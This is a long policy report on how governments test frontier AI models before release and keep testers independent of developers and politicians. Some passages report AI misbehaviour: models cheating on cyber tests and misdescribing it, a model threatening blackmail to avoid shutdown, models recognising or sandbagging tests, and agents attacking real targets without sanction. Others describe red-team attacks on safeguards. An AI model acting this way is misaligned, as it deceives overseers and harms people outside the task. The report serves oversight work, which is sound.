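Testing checkpoints requires accounts that stay open, enough computing power, and notice from the developer when a new version is ready. A separate agency could do it remotely or at its own secure site, without sharing the developer's premises, methods or decisions.

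Some testing still has to wait until the end, because a later checkpoint can be stronger than an earlier one, as happened with Mythos Preview. Safeguards may also not be ready until shortly before launch. If the final version is much more capable than earlier versions, the testers will need more than a quick check, and the release may have to wait.

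## What does a government need to test well?

A government needs skilled staff, plenty of computing power and a secure place to run dangerous experiments. The US center has far less money for these than its British counterpart. Governments have secret knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that developers lack. Working closely with developers has strengthened safeguards, but testers who use a developer's methods may make the same mistakes.

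### Getting the model to do its best

A capability test is misleading if the model fails for a reason other than lack of ability. AISI staff analysed 6,390 transcripts (records of what a model did during a test) and found refusals and faulty tool use, both of which can make a model look weaker than it is.

Too little computing power has the same effect. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, testers raised the limit on cyber tasks from 2.5 million tokens to 50 million. This increased the length of task that the best models could complete 80% of the time from about 2 hours of skilled human work to about 14. No model finished The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack, with a limit below 30 million tokens.

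Tight token limits affect long tasks most. In the cyber and software tests that the AI Security Institute (AISI) studied, a model uses thousands of tokens on a task that takes a person a minute, and millions on one that takes an hour. If a model's score is still rising when it runs out of tokens, the score is only a minimum estimate of its ability. AISI explains that the limits used to matter less because older models got stuck early and extra tokens rarely helped them. The usual limit is still enough for some tests, such as the medical test HealthBench, where every model stopped improving within it.

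A test can also make a model look too capable. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes cyber tests in which five models cheated in 7.8% to 14.1% of runs, for example by looking up solutions online. A tester who checked only the final answer could have counted such a run as a success. Asking the models didn't help much, because they described their behaviour as wrong less than half the time. In *Emerging trends in AI agent evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must examine everything an agent did. In practice that means relying partly on other AI systems, which can make mistakes, as METR's did at OpenAI.

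### Linking the test to real harm

A good test also has to measure the danger people are worried about. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) warns policymakers about companies that test models on narrow tasks, such as multiple-choice science questions, and then make much broader claims. A model could do very well on a virology exam and still be little help to a novice in a laboratory.

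An uplift study is a more direct test. Researchers give some volunteers access to a model, leave others without it, and compare how well the two groups do a task. These studies take longer than automated tests. Researchers also can't ask volunteers to make a real weapon, so they still have to choose a safe task that resembles the dangerous one.

Chen and colleagues cite a METR trial in which programmers expected AI tools to save them time but took longer with the tools than without them. The trial is too old to provide much evidence about current models, but it shows why a tester should measure a model's effect on people as well as its score.

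Tests of a model's behaviour need a comparison too. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a 2025 report in which UK AISI criticised many such tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses or control conditions. In one Anthropic experiment, researchers set out to elicit blackmail from a model and closed off its other options. The model threatened to reveal a user's affair to avoid being shut down. This was useful evidence that the model could blackmail someone, but poor evidence of how often it would.

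An evaluator working inside a company could make the same mistakes. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results useful now that companies have promised outsiders access to their operations. A tester with a company laptop could collect alarming transcripts for weeks without learning what causes the behaviour. Finding the cause might require rerunning a scenario with one detail changed, which an outside tester can often do remotely.

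### Models that recognise a test

Even a well-designed test can fail if the model detects it is being tested. NPR reports that OpenAI researcher Dan Selsam fears people are losing the ability to find out what models do when they think nobody is watching. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a section on the model's reasoning about how it will be graded. OpenAI later added a warning that finding no failures in its alignment tests does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

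A model could also deliberately do badly on a test to hide a dangerous ability. The AI Security Institute found that models could sometimes do this when testers prompted them to. But Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR there is fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals.

More realistic tests are harder for models to recognise as tests, but they can be dangerous. In the hacking test that led to unsanctioned attacks on real targets, UK AISI had turned on internet access so that the models would work under conditions closer to a human attacker's. According to OpenAI, nobody had told the agents explicitly how they could use the internet, which UK AISI considers a possible cause of the incident. A government that wants realistic tests also needs engineers who can contain them.

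### Money and computing power

The US center gets $10 million a year, about one-eighth of UK AISI's budget, according to the Associated Press. A 2025 proposal from the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), a policy research group, called for a much larger one.

| | Annual budget |
|---|---|
| US center | $10 million |
| UK AISI | About $80 million |
| Enlarged US center proposed by FAS | $67–155 million, plus $155–275 million to set it up |

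The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes 80 to 150 technical staff. Its proposed budget works out to roughly $0.8–1 million a year per technical employee, including computing and support. At that rate, the current $10 million would pay for only 10 to 12 technical staff.

Tests are also getting more expensive. Chen and colleagues report that some agents cost tens of thousands of dollars each to test on ExploitBench, a hacking benchmark. If the US center ran a $50,000 test on 30 models a year, that test alone would use 15% of its budget. A developer could provide the computing power for free, but that would make the center more dependent on the developer.

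The proposed center would have its own secure computing site with 128 to 512 advanced AI chips. Testing needs far fewer chips than training; Meta used 16,000 to train Llama 3.1. But the 128 to 512 estimate predates UK AISI's 2026 results on longer runs and may now be too low.

Securing the site would be the hard part, because it would hold model weights and nuclear secrets and would have to keep out hackers working for foreign governments. FAS wants the site's core disconnected from outside networks, with less sensitive tests run at the Energy Department's laboratories. It says the risk of theft would be unacceptable if the center held the weights of frontier models without such a site. The site would take well over a year to build, but the center could use the laboratories' classified computers in the meantime.

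### Hiring people who could work for the developers

Developers have more people than governments and can pay them more. Hatheway (2026), in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*, writes that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector, and that most researchers able to evaluate frontier systems work for the companies building them. The private sector also holds nearly 80% of the world's AI computing power.

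A government can still recruit skilled technical staff on lower pay. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit UK AISI with attracting top technical people despite paying less than the private sector, and say its pre-release tests found dozens of vulnerabilities. FAS suggests faster hiring, higher federal pay scales and retention bonuses for the American center. These measures would probably narrow the gap with private employers but not close it.

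A small government team cannot repeat all of a developer's testing. OpenAI counted more than 5,000 hours of internal and external testing of the biological safeguards for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent, a product that can use websites for its user. Ten government testers working full time would need about three months to match that. A small team would do better to check a sample of the developer's work and concentrate on subjects the government knows more about than the developer does.

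### What governments know that companies don't

Nuclear weapons are the clearest example. Much of the relevant knowledge is secret, so a developer may be unable to tell whether a model's answer is dangerous or just wrong. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department that maintains the country's nuclear weapons, has staff who can tell the difference.

Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the NNSA began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in April 2024 and later tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Anthropic believed this was the first time anyone had used a frontier model in a top secret environment.

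Governments have a similar advantage in cybersecurity, where intelligence agencies may know about attack methods and weaknesses that are not public. Their advantage in biology is probably smaller, because much of the science is published. But they may still know more about past weapons programmes and which groups are trying to make weapons now.

Secrecy also makes it harder to fix problems. If officials find that a model has revealed something classified, they may be unable to tell the developer what was wrong with the answer.

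### The nuclear classifier

The NNSA and Anthropic found a way around this problem. They developed a classifier, an AI system that sorts text into categories, to detect conversations about making nuclear weapons. Anthropic describes four steps:

1. NNSA staff spent a year attacking Claude models in a secure environment.
2. They wrote a list of warning signs that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The list left out anything too secret to share with Anthropic.
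3. Anthropic turned the list into a classifier.
4. Anthropic used examples from the NNSA to generate hundreds of artificial prompts and ran them through the classifier. The NNSA checked the results, Anthropic made changes, and they repeated the process.

Because the prompts were artificial, Anthropic did not have to hand over its users' conversations. This let both sides build something together without revealing their secrets.

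In preliminary tests, the classifier caught 94.8% of the prompts about weapons and raised no false alarms. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were correct. If these figures come from the same set of prompts, about 73% of that set was harmful, because the 5.2% of harmful prompts that the classifier missed made up 3.8% of the total. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports a total of more than 300 prompts, so perhaps 80 were harmless. With so few harmless prompts, a classifier with a true false-alarm rate of 1% would still raise no false alarms nearly half the time.

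This matters because nearly all real conversations are harmless. If one in 100,000 were about making a nuclear weapon, even a 1% false-alarm rate would produce about 1,000 false alarms for every real case. When Anthropic tried the classifier on some of Claude's real traffic, it flagged harmless conversations about news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviewed several flagged conversations together, correctly classified them as harmless. The classifier also caught prompts from Anthropic's own red team, who did not know it was running.

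The project is good evidence that a government and a developer can combine their knowledge, but weaker evidence about where testers should work. The NNSA tested in a secure environment, and Anthropic describes exchanging lists, prompts and results rather than sharing an office.

### From joint tests to joint work on safeguards

The British and American institutes agreed in April 2024 to test models together, share access to them and exchange experts. That year they tested two American models before release, and the AI Security Institute published the results for an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet in November and for OpenAI's o1 in December. In 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3, an open-weight model that was behind the leading closed American models in cyber capability.

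The work with developers in 2025 went beyond a single test before release. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the US center found two new weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent. The testers first thought that the product's other protections made these weaknesses useless to an attacker. They then combined them with a way of misleading the AI itself, and the attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day. The center had seen the product before its release but carried out this attack afterward, on the released version.

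UK AISI spent months attacking OpenAI's biological safeguards, with meetings about once a week. OpenAI gave it internal rules, unreleased versions of the safeguards, and the reasoning of the system that monitors for misuse. The company also turned off account bans so the testers could keep trying.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar work by both institutes on several versions of Anthropic's filters, with daily contact at critical times. The testers could see the score a filter gave each attempt, so they knew when they were closer to getting past it. One attack led Anthropic to redesign its safeguards rather than just block that attack.

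### What did working closely add?

Inside information helped UK AISI search for weaknesses more efficiently. OpenAI says this information helped AISI find some failures that attackers would have had much more trouble finding. AISI's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* also credits access to non-public tools and to details of the safeguards. Repeated rounds then let the testers attack each repair. OpenAI reports that AISI considered the safeguards substantially stronger by the end.

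The companies wrote the detailed accounts, and no second team tried the same task without the inside information. Still, quick repairs and a redesign are more concrete evidence of usefulness than praise from either side.

Testers with inside information can also make an attack look easier than it would be for a criminal, who would not know the filter's scores and might lose an account after a few attempts. Their results are therefore more useful for fixing safeguards than for estimating how often real attackers would succeed. To estimate that, another group of testers could attack the final product with only a customer's access.

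Neither company describes government testers working in its offices. Frequent meetings and special access to systems seem to have been enough for this kind of work.

### What do the latest government tests show?

Most recent published results are British, because the US center has stopped publishing its assessments. UK AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5 used 95 narrow cyber tasks at four levels of difficulty. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* gives the average pass rates on expert tasks:

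| Model | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 71.4% |
| Mythos Preview | 68.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 52.4% |
| Opus 4.7 | 48.6% |

The first two models differ by less than three tasks, so their order is weak evidence of which is better. The gap between those two and the others is more convincing. One advantage of a government tester that several companies trust is that it can make this comparison, which a developer testing only its own models could not easily do.

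On September 28, 2026, the institute published an evaluation of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour. In simulations, the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. These attacks tamper with software that other people's systems rely on. OpenAI had published its own system card more than three weeks earlier.

Tests like these need constant replacement, because once models can complete nearly every task in a test, the test can no longer show how much better the next model is. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models could complete was doubling every 8 months. By February it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months, and it then found that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 were well ahead of both trends.

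### Shared blind spots

A second test is most useful when it can catch what the first one missed. Suppose a developer and a government tester each have a 20% chance of missing a particular danger. If their misses are independent, the chance that both miss it is 4%. If they use the same method and always miss the same things, the chance is 20%, and the second test adds nothing. If their misses are partly correlated, the chance is *q*² + *rq*(1 − *q*), where *q* is each tester's chance of a miss and *r* is the correlation between their misses. With a correlation of 0.5, it is 12%.

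For example, if a developer and a government both stopped a test at 2.5 million tokens, that shared limit could lead both to conclude that a model manages only two-hour tasks when it can manage 14-hour ones. Their agreement would make the wrong conclusion seem more reliable.

The nuclear classifier has a similar weakness. The NNSA provided the warning signs and also the examples behind the test prompts. If its experts had overlooked some way of asking for help with a weapon, the classifier and its test could both have missed it. Prompts from weapons experts who had not seen the NNSA's list would have been a stronger check.

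A government office that is separate from developers may still use the same testing methods as they do. Evaluation is a small field, some government testers used to work for developers, and many organisations use the same software. UK AISI gives its tools away, so a fault in them could affect tests around the world. Sharing tools also lets more people find faults and compare results.

Testers with different expertise may help more. The US center's successful attack on ChatGPT Agent combined ordinary hacking with a trick aimed at the AI. OpenAI's own testing had apparently missed it, even though OpenAI knew its product much better.

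### Tuning models to the test

Developers may also learn what a government test contains and adjust their models to pass it. Manheim writes in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid* that developers often try to improve their results on known tests, sometimes by using similar practice data, even when the questions have not leaked. Chowdhury and Kumar make a related point in *Why AI evals need to reflect the real world* about Goodhart's law, which says that a measure tends to become less useful once people make it a target.

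In a dangerous-capability test, a developer could train a model to refuse the known questions while leaving the underlying knowledge in place. In a safeguard test, the developer could block only the exact attacks that the government reported. A developer could do this in good faith, because the government wants the reported problems fixed. Testers can check whether a fix addresses the underlying weakness by trying new attacks of the same kind.

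OpenAI has partly acknowledged this problem. Its revised GPT-6 Astra system card identifies which alignment tests OpenAI built after training. Those tests are better evidence than tests that resemble the training, because the model has had less chance to learn the expected answers.

A government can limit the risk by telling developers what it found without sharing all of its questions, keeping some tests in reserve, and replacing those that developers have seen. But if the tests run on a developer's servers, the developer may be able to read the questions, and Bucknall and colleagues argue that it is hard to fully trust evaluators who can't keep their questions private. Running the tests at a secure government site would avoid this, but it would be harder for the developer's engineers to help when something went wrong.

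## Whom must the tester be independent of, and how?

A government tester needs to be independent of the developers whose models it examines, and also of the politicians who control its staff, money and publications. A tester can have one kind of independence without the other. Developers do not fund the US center, but White House officials have stopped its public reports. Those officials cannot stop METR from publishing, but METR can work inside Anthropic only while Anthropic allows it.

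| Tester | Independence from developers | Independence from political direction |
|---|---|---|
| US center | Taxpayers fund it, but developers can refuse it a model | Weak, because the White House can change its leaders and stop its reports |
| UK AISI | Taxpayers fund it, but developers can refuse it a model | Limited, because it belongs to a ministry, though it publishes many results |
| NSA | Taxpayers fund it, but submitting a model is voluntary | Weak, because it belongs to the Pentagon |
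| METR | It takes no payment from developers, but needs their permission | Strong |
| Auditors under the September accord | Weak, because each company hires its own | Fairly strong, because officials do not appoint them |

Moving testers into a company's offices changes only their relationship with the developer. A government inspector stationed at OpenAI would have the same political superiors as a colleague in Washington.

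### How developers can influence a tester

Payment is the most obvious way a developer can influence a tester. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) describes how companies shop around for a lenient auditor, which gives auditors a reason to be lenient. The prospect of other work can have a similar effect. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) cites a study in which financial auditors tended to do worse audits for clients who were willing to buy other services from them later.

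A tester that takes no money from a developer still needs access to its model, so the developer can reward a friendly tester with early access and give a critical one less time, an older checkpoint or nothing. A company may be more reluctant to do this to a government than to a small non-profit.

Testers' careers matter to their independence because so few people can do this work. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that many experts on frontier AI own shares in the companies that build it. A tester with such shares could lose money by writing a report that delays a launch, and one who hopes to work for a developer may not want to annoy it. The paper's recommended remedies include public registers of conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods, which make people wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. Instead of imposing a cooling-off period, a team with enough people could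 keep new staff away from their former employer's models, which would deter fewer recruits.

Shared methods can give the developer a say in what the tester looks for. *Outsider Oversight* criticises a "cooperative audit" of Pymetrics, which sells hiring software, because the company helped frame the auditors' questions. The same objection applies to some joint testing of AI models. A developer's engineers can explain a strange result without much harm to the tester's independence, but if they also choose the questions, they can steer the tester away from a weakness they know about.

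The last way a developer can influence a tester is by controlling publication. HireVue, another hiring software company, made people sign a confidentiality agreement before they could read its audit. AI companies' terms vary, and METR has more freedom to publish at Anthropic than it had in its investigation at OpenAI. Even a developer that can't veto a report can influence it if the tester worries about being invited back.

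### A trial with pollution auditors

The best evidence on payment comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year randomised trial there with the state's pollution regulator (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

Gujarat already required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured their emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator. Auditors had to renew their certification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certification for inaccurate reports. But the plants chose the auditors and paid them about 24,000 rupees on average, well below the cost of taking the measurements properly, so some auditors were probably not taking them at all.

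The trial covered 473 plants. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of them to a reformed system and left the other 240 under the old one. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the plants had to use them.
2. A central fund paid the auditors a flat fee of 45,000 rupees.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
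4. In the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how well their readings matched the repeat ones.

Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit, often just below it. The reform reduced false passes by 80%, to about 6% of readings. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and the improvement remained when the researchers compared each firm's work under the two systems. The reform therefore didn't work just by bringing in auditors who were more honest.

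Average pollution from the plants also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a measure of how much pollution varied), mostly because the dirtiest plants polluted less. The regulator reserved its harshest penalties for those plants, so they had the most to fear from an accurate report.

The researchers introduced all parts of the reform together, so the trial can't show how much each part contributed. They argue that the parts support one another. Without the repeat visits, a plant could secretly pay an auditor for a good report. With repeat visits but no random assignment, an auditor could still win business through a reputation for leniency.

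### How far does the comparison go?

The trial is most relevant to the auditors that American developers promised to hire by the end of 2026. Each company will choose its own auditor, as the plants did under Gujarat's old system. AI auditors may be more honest than Gujarat's were, because they have reputations to protect and the public is watching. But Gujarat's certification and rotation rules did not make up for letting plants choose their auditors, so similar rules may not be enough for AI.

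Government testers already get their income from taxpayers, so the more useful lesson for them is that plants in the reformed system could not dismiss an auditor who gave them a bad report. A developer can in effect dismiss the US center or UK AISI by withholding its next model. A legal right to test, like the European Commission's, would remove much of the pressure this puts on testers.

Testing AI models differs from auditing factories in some big ways. Two technicians who measure the same smoke with the same equipment can expect similar answers, but two good teams may disagree about how dangerous a model is. More than 30 audit firms took part each year in Gujarat, enough to assign them at random, but few organisations can test a frontier model well. Gujarat's regulator could also close a plant or cut off its electricity. The US center has no such power, so more honest reports might change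 developers' behaviour less. The researchers warn that their findings may not apply to other industries.

Repeating a sample of tests should still be useful for AI. A government that relies on developers' own results could repeat some tests at random and look especially closely at models that score just below a danger threshold, since the suspicious readings in Gujarat clustered just below the legal limit.

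### The AI Evaluator Forum's conditions

In September 2026 more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations signed AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter about private evaluators working inside AI companies. They included the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton and Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA. The letter sets five conditions:

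1. **Independence.** Developers should not own or govern the evaluator, do other significant business with it, or make any payment depend on what it finds. The evaluator keeps full editorial control and discloses its conflicts of interest.
2. **Different viewpoints.** Each company should host several evaluators with different expertise, and let them publish their disagreements with one another and with its staff.
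3. **Transparency.** Evaluators should publish their methods, findings and terms of access. The company can redact certain kinds of sensitive information, but only for a limited time. Evaluators should also be able to speak directly to the board.
4. **Protection from retaliation.** An unflattering finding should not lead to a lawsuit or a loss of funding.
5. **Access.** Evaluators should see as much as senior employees who do similar work, apart from sensitive data about customers and other outsiders, and should be able to talk to staff one to one.

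These conditions address every route of influence described above, some more fully than others. They still let a company choose its evaluator and pay it a fixed fee. After Gujarat, that looks like a weakness, because the evaluator may still want to be rehired. The funding protection in the fourth condition would help if the money came from someone other than the company. Hosting several evaluators would also help, since one lenient report would stand out if the others were critical.

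Some signatories work for organisations that could get this access, such as METR and Transluce, so they have an interest in more embedding. But the conditions would restrict those organisations as well as the companies. The AI Evaluator Forum says that embedded evaluators should complement other oversight, not replace it.

The letter was not written for government testers and does not mention political interference. The US center would fail the third condition because the White House, not a developer, stopped its reports.

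### The director removed after days

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to lead the US center. He was out within days, and accounts differ on why.

According to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times, the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and some officials thought this was because of the White House's feud with Anthropic. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House acted after realising Burns had worked for Anthropic. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that Burns was still joining the center when the Commerce Department chose someone else, and that an official said only that the department had decided to move in a different direction.

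A former Anthropic employee who judges Anthropic's models has a possible conflict of interest. But the usual remedy is a rule that covers every developer, and there is little sign of one here. Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, was still the center's head of AI safety in July, according to Transformer. If the press reports are right, Burns lost the job over ties to one company that the administration was fighting.

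Burns's successor resigned in July. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department expected to announce a new director within weeks, but the department had not done so by November. The acting director also runs NIST and so has less time to defend the center, and its staff have seen how quickly a director can lose the job.

### The halted reports

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told the center to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the new executive order. White House officials also told it to take down its announcement of the agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, Hindustan Times reports.

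The motive seems to have been to control testing more than to protect the industry. Some officials saw the halt as a sign that Cairncross and his allies wanted more say over model evaluation. Others complained that the order assigned work the center was already doing to a new group. OpenAI wanted the center to keep its power. Political direction can therefore weaken a tester even when a leading developer supports it.

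The halt may not have covered everything. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reports that the center had published assessments of two Chinese models, DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so its assessment probably appeared around the time of the halt or later. If the center can publish only about Chinese models, the public will learn little from it about American models.

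On June 30 Senator Ted Budd, a Republican like President Trump, asked Cairncross and the president's science adviser in a letter to have the center resume publishing, according to his office's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026). In November the center still had not resumed publishing its main safety research.

When a government tester stays silent about its findings, the developer can also speak for it. Around the time the Commerce Department lifted its export controls, Anthropic said the center's researchers had tested its safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong" (Mitchell, in *SCOOP*). That may well be accurate, but readers had only the company's account of what the government found.

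The center could keep its test questions and the details of hacking methods secret and still publish scores and general conclusions, as UK AISI does.

### Reporting to the White House

In November 2026 the Associated Press article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* said that officials at the center had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. It cited two former government officials who spoke anonymously. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center.

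Formally, the center is still an independent division of the Commerce Department. Critics fear that the White House could alter or tone down its findings to please the technology industry. There is no public evidence that this has happened. But an informal arrangement makes it hard to check, because there may be no record of who asked for a change or why.

The Associated Press also gives the opposite view, that moving closer to President Trump could bring the center more prominence and perhaps more money. The center would benefit from both, since it had little influence on the decisions about Mythos and GPT-5.6. It was also not part of Gold Eagle, a White House programme launched in July to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across the government, although the Commerce Department as a whole took part, as NDTV notes.

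Britain offers some support for this view. UK AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's AI adviser. A former chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, became the institute's interim director in 2025. Transformer reports that the institute has more staff, money and influence across government than the US center. These ties to government may be a result of the institute's success as well as a cause.

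A tester can advise political leaders without letting them edit its findings. UK AISI comes closer to this than the US center does, because it reports to ministers but still publishes. But the law does not strongly protect its independence, and a different government could treat it as the White House has treated the US center. Closeness to leaders is most useful when the tester can bring bad news to someone with the power to act, but it becomes a problem if that person can also keep the news from everyone else.

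### The government as customer and opponent

Governments also buy and use AI models, and they sometimes have disputes with the companies that make them. The Pentagon has done all three with Anthropic.

In July 2025 four American AI companies, including Anthropic, won Pentagon contracts worth up to $200 million each, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Government and Anthropic* (2026). The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic asked for exceptions for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, 2026, after talks failed, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the company was a supply-chain risk to national security.

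The Pentagon made this designation under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court. In August a federal judge in California struck down the first, finding it "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, 2026). In September an appeals court in Washington upheld the second by two votes to one. By mid-November Anthropic had challenged that ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

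The government's case had some basis. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms of use. The court thought it reasonable to worry that a model might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. The second law, unlike the first, did not require the Pentagon to show that Anthropic meant any harm.

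On the other side, 17 former national security officials asked the court to reconsider in October. They pointed out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before making the formal determination, and argued that the reasons came afterwards. They warned that the ruling would let a government punish any company that "falls out of favor" (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*).

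This dispute was about procurement, not pre-deployment testing, but it makes test results harder to trust. If a government tester found a serious danger in an Anthropic model, the company's supporters could dismiss the finding as another attack. If the tester cleared a model from a company that the Pentagon relies on, critics could suspect it of doing that company a favour. Publishing the evidence would help outsiders judge the findings, but the US center has mostly stopped doing so.

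The June export controls had a similar problem. The White House said it first threatened Anthropic with them after learning that an organisation with ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to Mythos. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also describes personality clashes and ideological differences between the company and the administration. Both may have influenced the decision, and without a published technical assessment it is hard to tell how much the model's danger mattered.

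Buyers and safety testers can also want different things from a model. A model scores better on a safeguard test when it refuses dangerous requests, while a military customer may see some refusals as a fault. As a customer, the government still has a good reason to test carefully, because its own staff will suffer if the model fails. It has much less reason to tell the public about the faults it finds.

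### The NSA's double role

The NSA director sets the classified threshold for a covered frontier model and also seems to decide which models have crossed it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) criticises this combination because no qualified person outside the process can catch a mistake.

Many regulators both write and apply their rules, but here the threshold is secret. A developer that disagrees with a decision may be unable to see what standard the NSA used, and nobody outside the agency can tell whether it applied that standard the same way to every company.

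The NSA has other interests in the outcome. It belongs to the department that Anthropic is suing, and in April it was reportedly using Anthropic's Mythos Preview, according to Mitchell. An intelligence agency may also want early access to a model that is exceptionally good at hacking, so that it can use the model in its own work. None of this shows that the NSA has judged a model unfairly, but an outside check would make its decisions easier to trust.

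The Federation of American Scientists proposes giving the assessment to federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute. These centers already have secure buildings and technical staff, and their agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they do not depend on developers for money. Government agencies would still make the final decision. The Federation acknowledges that an extra assessor would cost money and take time, which is limited because the whole review lasts at most 30 days.

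These centers would be more independent of developers than most private evaluators, but less independent of the government, because the Pentagon would choose them and already gives them contracts. They could catch a technical error by the NSA, but might find it hard to resist pressure from the Pentagon.

### Protections

Independence from politics will probably need legislation. In July Congress was considering a bill that would write the US center's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million a year. Transformer argues that a legal basis would help protect the center from political influence. But officials could still replace the director or delay a report unless the law restricted that too. American presidents have wide powers to dismiss officials, so a fixed term for the director might not survive a court challenge.

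These protections address the main failures:

| Protection | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| The developer neither pays the tester nor chooses it | The tester softens its findings to keep the work |
| A law or long contract guarantees access to future models | The developer withholds its next model after a critical report |
| Testers sell their shares in developers and do not judge a recent employer's models | Money or loyalty affects the result |
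| A second team repeats a random sample of tests | False reports and careless mistakes go unnoticed |
| The tester publishes by a fixed date, with narrow grounds for redaction | A company or politician hides an unwelcome finding |
| The director has a fixed term, and the government must give public reasons for an early dismissal | Officials remove a director for political reasons |
| Instructions to the tester must be in writing | Officials influence findings without leaving a record |
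| Officials who buy from a developer or are fighting it in court do not judge its models | A contract or dispute affects the result |
| Outside experts with security clearances review the secret threshold and how the NSA applies it | The NSA makes a mistake that nobody else can see |

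## What have nuclear power and banking learned from inspectors stationed inside firms?

Inspectors who work inside a firm see more of it than visitors do, but they still miss faults, and some become reluctant to challenge it. American nuclear and banking regulators have known about both problems for decades but have kept their resident inspectors. They try to protect these inspectors' judgement by limiting how long they stay at one firm, sending colleagues from elsewhere to visit, and restricting which jobs they can take afterwards. Staff shortages have weakened the limits on how long inspectors stay.

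### Why the United States split its atomic agency

Until 1975 the Atomic Energy Commission both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power. Congress had given it both jobs in 1954, when there was hardly an industry to regulate. By the early 1970s critics, including some of the government's own reactor scientists, argued that the agency's eagerness to get reactors built kept it from asking hard questions about their emergency cooling. In 1974 Congress voted to abolish the agency, giving licensing and inspection to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and research and promotion to an agency that later became part of the Energy Department.

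The split separated the regulator's purpose from the industry's, but the United States moved its inspectors closer to the plants. The old agency had already begun a trial in June 1974 in which two inspectors lived near four reactor sites, according to *Is It Working*, an early review of the programme. The NRC adopted the idea in 1977 and posted 20 inspectors the next year. It expanded the programme quickly after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 and had resident inspectors at every operating plant by 1981, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders*.

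AI testers have not been split off in a similar way, since the US center and UK AISI both belong to departments that also promote economic growth. Applying the 1974 remedy would mean moving the testers to a different agency, regardless of where they physically work.

Such a split may not last. *Trump has undermined the agency tasked with making sure America never has*, a CNN article by Nilsen, reports that the White House budget office can now review and approve reactor safety rules, which the NRC used to decide alone. Allison Macfarlane, a former NRC chair, told CNN that the country no longer has an independent nuclear regulator.

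### What a resident inspector does

A federal rule, 10 C.F.R. 50.70, gives resident inspectors "immediate unfettered access" to the plant, equivalent to a regular employee's, once they have shown identification and followed the security and radiation rules (FindLaw). The company must also provide an office where nobody can watch or overhear the inspector. The rule suggests 250 square feet, and the NRC supplies its own furniture and communications equipment. Plant staff may not warn colleagues that an inspector has arrived.

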